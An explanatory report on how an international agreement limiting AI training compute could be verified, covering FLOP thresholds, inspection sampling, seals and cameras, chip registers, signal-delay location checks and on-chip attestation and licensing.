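# Verifying agreements on AI compute: methods, institutions and setup time

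## What a compute agreement limits and how setup time is counted

An agreement on AI compute would commit states to limit, or at least report, their use of the chips that train and run advanced AI models, and to let others check that they comply. These AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Compute means the chips' processing capacity, or the amount of calculation they perform. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, while inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Proposed limits apply mainly to training.

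No agreement of this kind between rival states appears to be in force. According to the US Treasury Secretary's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US and Chinese presidents agreed at their November 2026 summit that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The account includes no limit on compute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

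### Why the chips

Compute is easier to limit than data, algorithms or finished models, because anyone who holds those can copy them and pass them on, while chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists rather than a statement of UN policy, adds that frontier models need huge amounts of compute, that the clusters are large enough to notice, and that inspectors can quantify their capacity.

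Few firms make the hardware, which makes verification much easier. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits. The chips are also expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 10,000 would cost about $300 million, excluding the building and power supply.

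Governments worry about what AI models can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Report, cap or halt

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format the chip uses. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. A compute threshold is the amount of calculation, or of chip capacity, above which an agreement's duties or bans apply.

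The least restrictive rule is a reporting requirement. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider verifies the notification before granting access to the chips. A cap is stricter and forbids any single training run above a set size. A halt is meant to stop the frontier from advancing at all. It requires a cap low enough to exclude new frontier models and, according to its advocates, limits on research that would let developers achieve more with less compute.

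Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that combines all three and puts numbers on them, though they call the numbers guesses. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the MIRI draft:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run in advance, with all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP, and inspectors then monitor it.
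- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

A tighter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model that already exists. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and states cannot recall those whose parameters are public, but they can try to stop large modifications. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier when the draft appeared, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling is therefore below what developers had already done, so the cap amounts to a halt.

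The draft and its commentary conflict on the middle band. Article IV requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the facility, but its notes describe "reporting but not approval". The difference has a large effect on setup time, because a reporting rule needs an office that can receive and read files, while an approval rule needs inspectors from two rival states on site before a run can begin.

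The draft also sets a capacity threshold, requiring any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster at that threshold would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP under the draft's assumptions, so the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Someone could still link many small clusters together, but the draft counts chips joined by fast connections as one cluster.

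Two things could weaken these limits. First, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a legal run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken nearly 9 × 10²⁴. Second, the draft largely permits inference, on the judgement that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old. If it no longer holds, verifiers will have to examine what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

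### How long a forbidden run takes

An inspector needs to know how many days a violation takes. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, which is close to 10¹⁵. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of peak speed. A cluster of 10,000 then delivers

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

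Dividing 10²⁴ by that rate gives 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten times as long, about a month. The same arithmetic for other cluster sizes:

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
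| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |

The results depend on the assumed utilisation and number format. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would take 1.2 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation and an 8-bit format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast. A verifier would be wise to plan on this shorter time, since a cheat can use the faster format too.

Inspectors who visit a 10,000-chip data centre once a month may arrive almost four weeks after an illegal run has finished, even if they never fail to spot its traces. By then the trained model is a file that the violator can copy and move elsewhere. Once a dangerous model exists, Scher and colleagues argue, limits on training no longer suffice and states have to control its use as well. Detection therefore has to be both likely and early enough to leave time for deciding on a response and carrying it out. The draft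 gives a suspected state five days to clarify a concern, but a 10,000-chip run to 10²⁴ FLOP would take less time than that.

The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the level expected to be dangerous, which leaves some time to detect a violation. A violator with 10,000 chips who needed 10²⁵ FLOP would take most of a month to reach it after crossing the ceiling. With 100,000 chips, it would take three days. Periodic visits might be enough for a cluster of a hundred chips, but the largest sites need something close to continuous monitoring.

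### What a verifier has to check

The verifier is the state or body that does the checking, and the inspected party is the state or company whose chips it checks. The inspected party complies if its declared chips are where they should be, they do only what the agreement allows, and it has no significant hidden stock of chips.

Checking location begins with a declaration, the inspected party's formal statement of its sites, chips or workloads. Inspectors can compare the declaration with what they count on site, and they must also account for chips that later arrive or leave. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine the same problem for American export controls. They add a check on who is using the chips, since an illegitimate customer can rent a chip from abroad while it stays in an authorised building. They consider methods a government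 could implement in about a year, and suggest that these could also help monitor future international agreements.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could show that its chips do only what an agreement allows. The data centre would keep a register of the chips' activities, let the verifier test it, and then show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A data centre with 10,000 chips works through 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if the verifier cannot account for a tenth of them, they could hide one forbidden run of that size. With 100,000 chips, a hundredth of the month's chip-hours would be enough.

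Both of these checks need a known, cooperative owner, so they don't work on hidden chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), checks on how declared chips are used are only as effective as the monitoring system's coverage of the total stock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Even 99.9% coverage would leave about 20,000 unaccounted for, and if these were as fast as H100s, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half. The threshold for a "significant" hidden stock therefore has to be an absolute number of chips rather than a percentage, and the lower it is, the harder the search.

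Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem a little differently, separating newly made chips from those already in circulation. If every new chip goes straight from the factory into monitoring, the search for hidden chips is in principle needed only at the start of the agreement, but if some new chips escape monitoring, the search has to continue indefinitely.

### From signature to routine verification

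Setup time runs from signature until verification reaches the level of confidence the parties have agreed on. It has six stages, which can overlap.

| Stage | Complete when | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Governments have signed the text | Legal force |
| Entry into force | The duties bind the parties | Staff, equipment, access to sites |
| Working inspectorate | The organisation that employs the inspectors can send them out with equipment and agreed procedures | Any sight of a data centre |
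| First inspection | Inspectors have visited one declared site | All the other sites |
| Completed baseline | Inspectors have checked the initial declarations | Knowledge of what the chips do between visits; hidden chips |
| Routine verification | Repeated checks support all three claims at the agreed confidence | Nothing at first, though new chips and new evasions can reopen gaps |

The early stages can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, their treaty on strategic nuclear arms, in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. Comparing proposed timetables therefore requires knowing which event each one starts from. The MIRI draft's timetable starts at entry into force, so it omits the time ratification would take. Monitoring is due immediately for the largest clusters and only in the second year for the smallest. Some work, such as tracking chips and training inspectors,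 can begin before signature.

Even modest arrangements take time to set up after talks. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), even though a notification channel needs no inspectors or access to data centres.

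An inspectorate could open well before verification works. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if given access, but that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research and development. For checks built into the chips themselves, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years to impossible. An inspectorate could therefore have a headquarters, trained staff and a complete count of the declared chips, but still be unable to tell a rival government what those chips are computing.

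Parties can shorten that wait by switching off chips they cannot yet verify. The MIRI draft would station inspectors at the data centres from the outset and require owners to power off any chips for which the available methods cannot give enough assurance. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off long before they can confirm what it is calculating, but the owner cannot use the chip in the meantime.

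## Declarations and on-site inspection of data centres

Scher and Thiergart describe an inspection scheme in which each country reports where its AI data centres are, counts and identifies the chips in them, and keeps the list up to date. Inspectors then visit the sites and check a random sample of the listed chips. If visits are too infrequent to detect chips being moved, the scheme adds cameras and guarded exits to monitor the sites between visits.

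### The declaration

Avellar and Grunewald's work on American export controls contains the most detailed procedure. Before the visit, the company provides an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. Under an agreement between states, the inspectorate could receive much the same information.

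A declaration commits the owner to specific claims, such as that a certain chip is in rack 12. These claims prove nothing by themselves, but an inspector can test them one at a time. A state can easily show that it has what it declared, but struggles to show that it has nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) therefore starts from declared sites and objects and treats the search for omissions as a parallel effort.

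Governments may not start with a usable list of the chips in each data centre. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, has records of the chips shipped to each buyer, but these do not show what is in a given building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although one class of approved data centre operators must keep them and report twice a year. Many operators have their own equipment databases, which should make a first declaration easier to compile.

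### Counting and identifying the chips

On arrival, inspectors check the people who meet them against the names submitted in advance. They then find the sampled chips, read the serial numbers and compare them with the declaration and the owner's database. They photograph what they have checked and write a report listing any discrepancies and the owner's explanations. A complete match shows only that objects bearing the declared serial numbers were in the declared building that day.

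That leaves room for fakes. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for equipment already shipped to China. Checking only the serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

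Inspectors therefore have to examine labels for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment works. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined adversary. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for screening, then powering on a chip and verifying its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it. This second check takes longer and is only as reliable as the chip's protection of the key.

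An inspector who looks for each chip on the declared list can discover that one is missing but will never find an undeclared chip. To find undeclared chips, inspectors also have to pick racks at random and check every chip there against the list. Scher and Thiergart add power accounting, which compares the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A thousand extra chips at a site that size would add only 1% to the total, and the comparison becomes difficult where a site mixes old chips with new ones or AI chips with ordinary computers.

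Even a perfect count of the chips does not show what they compute, because an H100 looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The count does limit how much computation a site could have done. A site with 1,000 H100s, for example, needs about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it cannot have finished a training run of that size in a week by itself. Inspectors can also ask for the owner's activity logs, but Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list doctored logs among the ways to defeat an inspection. They think inspectors could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips themselves kept logs in some form.

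### How many chips to check

Nobody can examine every chip often, so the strength of an inspection depends on its sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the declared chips is false, meaning that they are missing or that something else is in their place. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false chip is therefore

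P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be large enough that (1 − *f*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. When *f* is small, the required *n* is about 3/*f*.

| Share of chips that are false | False chips at a 10,000-chip site | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Inspectors who never check the same chip twice need somewhat fewer.

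The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that were falsely declared, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If a thousand chips are missing from a data centre that declared 100,000, the share is 1%, and 300 checks would probably expose the gap. If a thousand are missing from a national stock of a million, the share is 0.1%, and inspectors need 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

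Three thousand checks is still manageable. If a team needs ten minutes (an illustrative figure) to find a chip, open the server and confirm what is inside, ten teams would finish in 50 hours, not counting travel. Checking all one million chips would take the same teams about eight years of 40-hour weeks. Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that frequent full inspections of every chip are infeasible.

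Sampling chips for inspection depends on the choice being random. If the host learns the sample a day ahead, it can move genuine chips into the places the inspectors will look. If the false chips are in rooms that are off limits, inspectors cannot find them however many chips they check elsewhere. Inspectors should draw the sample after the owner has committed to the declaration, then go straight to the racks.

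Checking every chip in each opened server is convenient, but it can also weaken the sample. A typical H100 server holds eight chips, so an inspector might open 38 servers and count that as about 300 checks. If the violator has replaced whole servers, these amount to only 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding a 1% diversion falls from 95% to about 32%.

The formula also holds only if each check reliably exposes a fake chip. If a check recognises a fake only half the time, *f* becomes *f*/2, and 300 checks at *f* = 1% give a 78% chance instead of 95%. If inspectors read only the labels and the labels are well forged, even 3,000 checks will find nothing. A smaller sample in which inspectors run each chip can therefore be more useful than a large one in which they only read labels.

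If clerical errors affect one record in a thousand, checking 3,000 records will turn up about three discrepancies even at a fully compliant site. The parties need an agreed way to resolve these discrepancies, or the first inspection could lead to an accusation over a clerical error.

### Seals, cameras and repeat visits

A count of chips starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave, but seals keep it reliable for longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, attaches seals with unique identifiers to containers of nuclear material, and its inspectors examine them on later visits. Seals on servers or racks would work the same way. If a seal is intact and genuine, the chips inside should be those the inspectors last saw, although the seal does not stop anyone from opening the server.

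Repairs complicate the use of seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and one with 100,000 would replace about 450, or more than one a day. Each replacement would break a seal, so someone would have to watch the work or inspect the server afterwards.

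Cameras can record such work and reveal removals before the next visit. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to show that nobody has added, removed or modified any. The IAEA already keeps cameras in tamper-indicating housings at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors in Iraq watched missile-engine test stands by remote-controlled camera.

The newer worry is a synthetic video feed that shows a compliant room while something else happens in the real one. Avellar and Grunewald propose several defences:

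- Each camera stores a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so that the viewer can tell which device the footage came from.
- Each camera is in view of another, so that tampering with one appears on its neighbour's footage.
- Laser scanners around the equipment detect movement independently of the video.

Inspectors can monitor a data centre's entrances and exits to catch what cameras inside may miss. START I allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor certain facilities continuously, and Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement in which everything entering or leaving a data centre passes through a gate that both sides watch. They think existing fences and cameras would probably suffice if both sides could monitor them jointly. Watching the gate helps to show that the declared chips are still inside, even if inspectors do not know which rack each one is in.

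Inspectors can also stay on site. Scher and colleagues propose keeping them there until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips allow fewer inspections. Resident inspectors can attend repairs, respond to a camera failure within minutes and see unusual deliveries.

Where permanent staff would be excessive, inspectors have to make repeat visits instead. Harack and colleagues propose checking all the hardware in a data centre at the outset, then reinspecting small portions after maintenance or at the verifier's request. They would add random visits for any checks on chip activity that must be done in person. Between visits, an inspector could direct a video walkthrough, which costs less than a visit but is easier to fake. The inspector would tell staff which rack to open and ask them to hold up a code to show that the video is live.

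### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections check what a state has declared. In the 1980s, the IAEA relied heavily on visits to declared facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald count this among the reasons it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A challenge inspection lets the verifier request a short-notice visit to a site, declared or not, where it suspects a violation.

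Wasil and colleagues use the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as their model. Its members can request an on-site inspection, but they have been reluctant to accuse one another formally. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, another precedent, is not yet in force but would allow inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. The search area for a suspected data centre could be much smaller, since inspectors would be looking for a building with a large power supply and a way to get rid of heat.

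A challenge inspection can establish whether chips are at the inspected site at the time of the visit. If the host delays entry, it may have removed the chips, so an empty room is weak evidence that none were there. Harack and colleagues note that a state could also request access to a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement, so the text has to define what may trigger a visit and where the inspectors may go.

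The usual answer to this fear of spying is managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors see but shows them enough to judge compliance. Nuclear inspections have used restricted routes, covers over sensitive equipment, and external weighing and measuring instead of direct viewing. In a data centre, staff could turn off screens, cover unrelated equipment and take inspectors only to the racks the inspectors have selected.

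Harack and colleagues are optimistic about such visits because very little of the secret information in AI work is visible in a server room. Inspectors can see the layout, hardware and cables they came to check, but not the model or its training data, which are stored as files. Nuclear inspections are riskier in this respect, because inspectors might learn about a weapon's design or a base's weaknesses by looking around.

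The optimism is less justified for military sites. An armed force that depends on its AI chips may not want a rival to know where they all are, and visiting inspectors would see the surroundings as well as the chips. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, which is easier for new data centres than for existing ones. Photographs could also expose sensitive information. The export-control procedure has inspectors upload pictures stamped with time and location, but under an agreement between rivals, the host would probably insist on reviewing every image before it left the site.

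Managed access also conflicts with random sampling. If a host may cover 2% of the racks at a 10,000-chip site, inspectors cannot sample about 200 chips, and 200 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months. One solution is to let the host cover labels and screens but never a space large enough to hold a server. Another is to require alternative evidence for every covered rack, such as its weight or power use. Negotiators would have to settle the choice in advance, because disputes during an inspection would take up inspectors' time.

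### What the proposals ask of inspectors

Proposals differ in how much inspectors would have to do. Wasil and colleagues propose the longest list of tasks. Their inspectors would catalogue chip identifiers, check that the chips are approved models, add up the site's computing capacity, look for tampering, audit security and read the records of large training runs. Separate visits to AI developers could include interviews and code reviews. Hardware technicians can match serial numbers but may not be able to tell whether a training record is genuine, so this inspectorate would also need machine-learning engineers.

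Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors examine buildings and hardware, while "assessors" judge code, data and models inside tightly controlled facilities. Verification hardware in data centres and a neutral data centre that both sides trust would do most of the checking of computations. This narrows the inspectors' job, but they would still have to confirm that the verification hardware is correctly installed and that no other network connections bypass it. This system does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if states adopted them today, and they expect full-scale verification to require at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps a few.

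*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification, none of which is a visit to count chips. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in the chips, network taps (devices that intercept data passing between chips) and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Interviews need little preparation and can reveal what staff have been training, which counting chips cannot. Their value depends on how well a guilty employee can lie, which Baker and colleagues regard as uncertain.

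They also target larger uses of compute, involving thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors looking for use on that scale could ignore small clusters, whereas the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would give its inspectors far more sites to visit, even if each inspection were simple.

### Whether inspections could begin almost immediately

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's research repeats their view that inspections could start at once. It concludes that states could count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras "almost immediately with current technology", provided they have physical access and a more detailed agreement.

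The claim is largely right about the technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now and cites earlier research that found no technological hurdles to periodic visits. Cameras are a partial exception because, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the purpose-built ones the IAEA uses are not commercially available. They found an off-the-shelf model with digital certificates but could not confirm that it stamps its footage with time and location.

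More demanding inspections are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level, which they consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

Access is a much larger obstacle than equipment. Inspectors need a legal right to enter buildings that often belong to private companies, and both sides must agree on how much notice the host gets, who draws the sample, and whether inspectors may open a running server. The verification protocol for START I ran to 500 pages, and the inspection rules for the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles also took extensive talks. Negotiators can borrow from those texts but would still have to devise managed-access measures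 for AI hardware, as Harack and colleagues point out.

Trained people are also scarce. BIS already conducts inspections abroad, but Avellar and Grunewald report that a small budget and outdated technology hamper its work. Even the $450 million requested for 2027, they say, would not fully make up the shortfall. They recommend on-site visits for high-risk exports rather than routinely. A compute agreement would make visits routine at every large site, and its inspectors would need both technical skill and the trust of a rival government. Who would pay and direct them is a separate question.

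The claim therefore holds for a first visit but not for a national baseline. Two willing governments could pick a data centre, agree on a short set of rules and send technicians to count its chips, perhaps within weeks. For a national baseline, Scher and Thiergart themselves warn that the start may be quite difficult, because millions of chips are already in circulation and nobody has tracked them centrally. Their detailed estimates, under a year for a register and chip counts and under two years for jointly monitored gates, are also longer than MIRI's wording suggests.

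## Chip registers, location checks and reporting by the hardware itself

Governments could keep a chip register, a central list that gives each AI chip an identifier and records who holds it and where. Inspectors could then compare an owner's declaration with records that the owner did not write. The chips can also supply evidence between visits, because many already contain a secret key for signing messages about their location, settings or activity. Researchers disagree about how far a rival government should trust these messages.

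### Recording a chip from factory to scrap

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip register to nuclear material accountancy, in which operators account for the material they handle. A chip register would need an entry whenever a chip changes form, owner or location.

| Event | What the register records | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Silicon wafers processed, working chips, rejects | A count at the factory |
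| Packaging | Serial number and the means to check the chip's signature | Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory |
| Sale | Seller, buyer, destination | Customs and payment records |
| Installation | Building, rack and server | An inspection; the first location check |
| Transfer | Old and new holder, dispatch and receipt | The two holders' separate entries |
| Destruction | Serial number, cause, witness | The remains of the chip |

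Fabrication is the most important stage for a chip register to cover, because nobody will notice later that a chip is missing if it was never recorded. For example, a factory that makes 60 chips per wafer, of which 45 work, would get 45,000 working chips and 15,000 rejects from 1,000 wafers (illustrative figures). If it falsely reported 1% of those 60,000 chips as rejects, 600 working chips would go unrecorded, and 600 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. The verifier therefore has to count the rejects as well as the working chips.

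Such supervision is practical only because so few factories make these chips. The same taxonomy cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. TSMC manufactures and packages most of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, so TSMC's records would cover much of the new supply. Memory deliveries provide a second count, because each chip of a given model needs a fixed amount of memory, and a batch of unreported chips would leave some deliveries unexplained.

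These bottlenecks help less with chips that China makes for itself. Chinese factories would have to accept the same counting, and chipmaking may not stay concentrated enough for a register to be feasible.

A chip can change hands several times between the factory and the data centre. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), described chips passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, with a chance of diversion at each sale. Chips are also shipped for testing. Tom's Hardware reported that C4ADS, an American non-profit, had traced Nvidia chips from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants provided a plausible reason for the shipments, and found that some went on to Hong Kong. A register would reveal such a detour only if each new holder had to confirm receipt and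 the previous holder remained responsible for the chips until then.

Companies used to send employees to follow a production run to its destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and open to abuse. Customs data are cheaper to check but may reveal little smuggling. C4ADS identified $13.4 million of chips on the South-East Asian route between 2022 and 2025, worth about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS found more trade through shell companies than on the South-East Asian route.

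The last entry is open to abuse as well. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, as at the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a national stock of a million would have 4,500 failures a year. If owners could remove chips from the register just by reporting them broken, 4,500 working H100s could disappear each year, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a week. Owners would therefore have to hand over each failed chip or destroy it in front of an inspector.

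A register would lack the early entries for chips already sold, so these chips would have to be added using sales records and the baseline inspection. Some have no known owner. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Epoch AI that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Declaring them could be awkward for China because it would reveal who bought them and how, so the parties may need to promise not to prosecute anyone on the basis of a declaration.

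### What a signal delay proves

A register says where a chip should be. A location check tests this with landmarks, trusted servers whose positions the verifier knows. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the reply. The signal had to reach the chip and come back, so if it travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

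*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km. The verifier can rule out China's southern island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. But the verifier cannot tell whether the chip is in Singapore or over the border in Malaysia. A second landmark elsewhere would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of both.

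Setting *v* at 150 km per millisecond is safer, because radio signals in air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, and an inspected party might have built a faster link than the verifier knows about. In the Singapore example, this widens the circle to 450 km, which still excludes Hainan.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it has been moved. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in the next street on a congested connection. Chips without power or a network connection cannot reply, so the check does not cover chips in transit or in storage. The agreement would need a rule for how long a chip may go without replying before someone inspects it in person.

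The delay locates the key that signed the reply, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. In that case, forwarding the random number to a chip in another country makes the reply arrive late because of the added travel time. If the owner could copy the key into another device, that device could answer from the approved site while the chip worked elsewhere. Location checks are therefore only as strong as the chip's protection of its key, and an occasional inspection is needed to confirm that the chip itself is at the approved site.

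*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that software alone could check chips' locations from communication delays in the near future, and recommended combining these checks with a central chip register. IAPS acknowledged that delays are much less precise than satellite positioning but considered them harder to falsify. It expected several dozen landmarks to be enough, and the total cost to be under $1 million over several years, roughly the price of 32 H100s.

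Feldgoise and his colleagues compared signal-delay checks with satellite positioning, network mapping, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by post. Only delay checks and in-person inspections met their four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then compared the costs of these two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports that in-person inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any scenario. The team still wanted inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up leads.

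That comparison concerns smuggling, where knowing the country is often enough. Verifying an agreement on compute requires knowing which building a chip is in, and delays are poorly suited to this. A kilometre of fibre adds only ten microseconds to the round trip. If the chip and the equipment around it take one millisecond to process the message, that adds as much delay as 100 km of fibre. An operator could therefore move a chip from a declared data centre to an unmonitored one across town without noticeably changing the delay.

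Landmarks also have to be close to the chips to be useful. Beijing is about 950 km from Seoul, so an American landmark in South Korea could provide very little information about the location of a chip near Beijing. The United States and China would each need landmarks inside the other country and would have to guard them against interference by the host.

### Attestation, usage logs and expiring licences

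Remote attestation is a signed message in which hardware reports its identity, location, settings or activity. On an H100, the manufacturer permanently fuses a secret key into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature. It can then sign a report for a remote computer to check. Anyone relying on the report has to trust the manufacturer, which installed the key and signs the firmware, and assume that the owner has not broken into the chip.

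The report shows which chip sent it and what firmware is running, but not whether a training run is legal. Showing that would require the work to run inside a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot alter, with the protection covering every chip in the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that current AI chips could not yet provide this protection across several chips at once, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. The existing features were built to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect the chip from an owner with physical access and a laboratory.

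A usage log would record how much work a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and the data it exchanges with other chips, so a verifier could read these without new hardware. However, engineers designed the counters to help find faults, and firmware can access them. The counters may be adequate for a regulator working with a cooperative cloud company, but a state could falsify their readings.

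Two proposed designs would make the count harder to falsify. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The other puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. The separate processor is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Both designs need new chips. Aarne and colleagues, whose estimate the taxonomy cites, expect development to take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four, so a reliable count would be five and a half to eight years away.

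Even if the counts are accurate, a thousand chips that each report 10²¹ FLOP could have done a thousand small jobs or a single forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the log would also have to show which chips worked together. Under one proposal, the firmware would save fingerprints of the model's parameters at intervals during training, and inspectors could later compare them with the owner's account of the run.

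Offline licensing goes beyond reporting because the chip stops working properly unless its licence is renewed. The chip produces a random number, which the owner takes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature, deducts its work from the allowance, and slows or stops when none is left. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip doesn't need a permanent network connection, so staff at a secure site could bring the licence in as a file.

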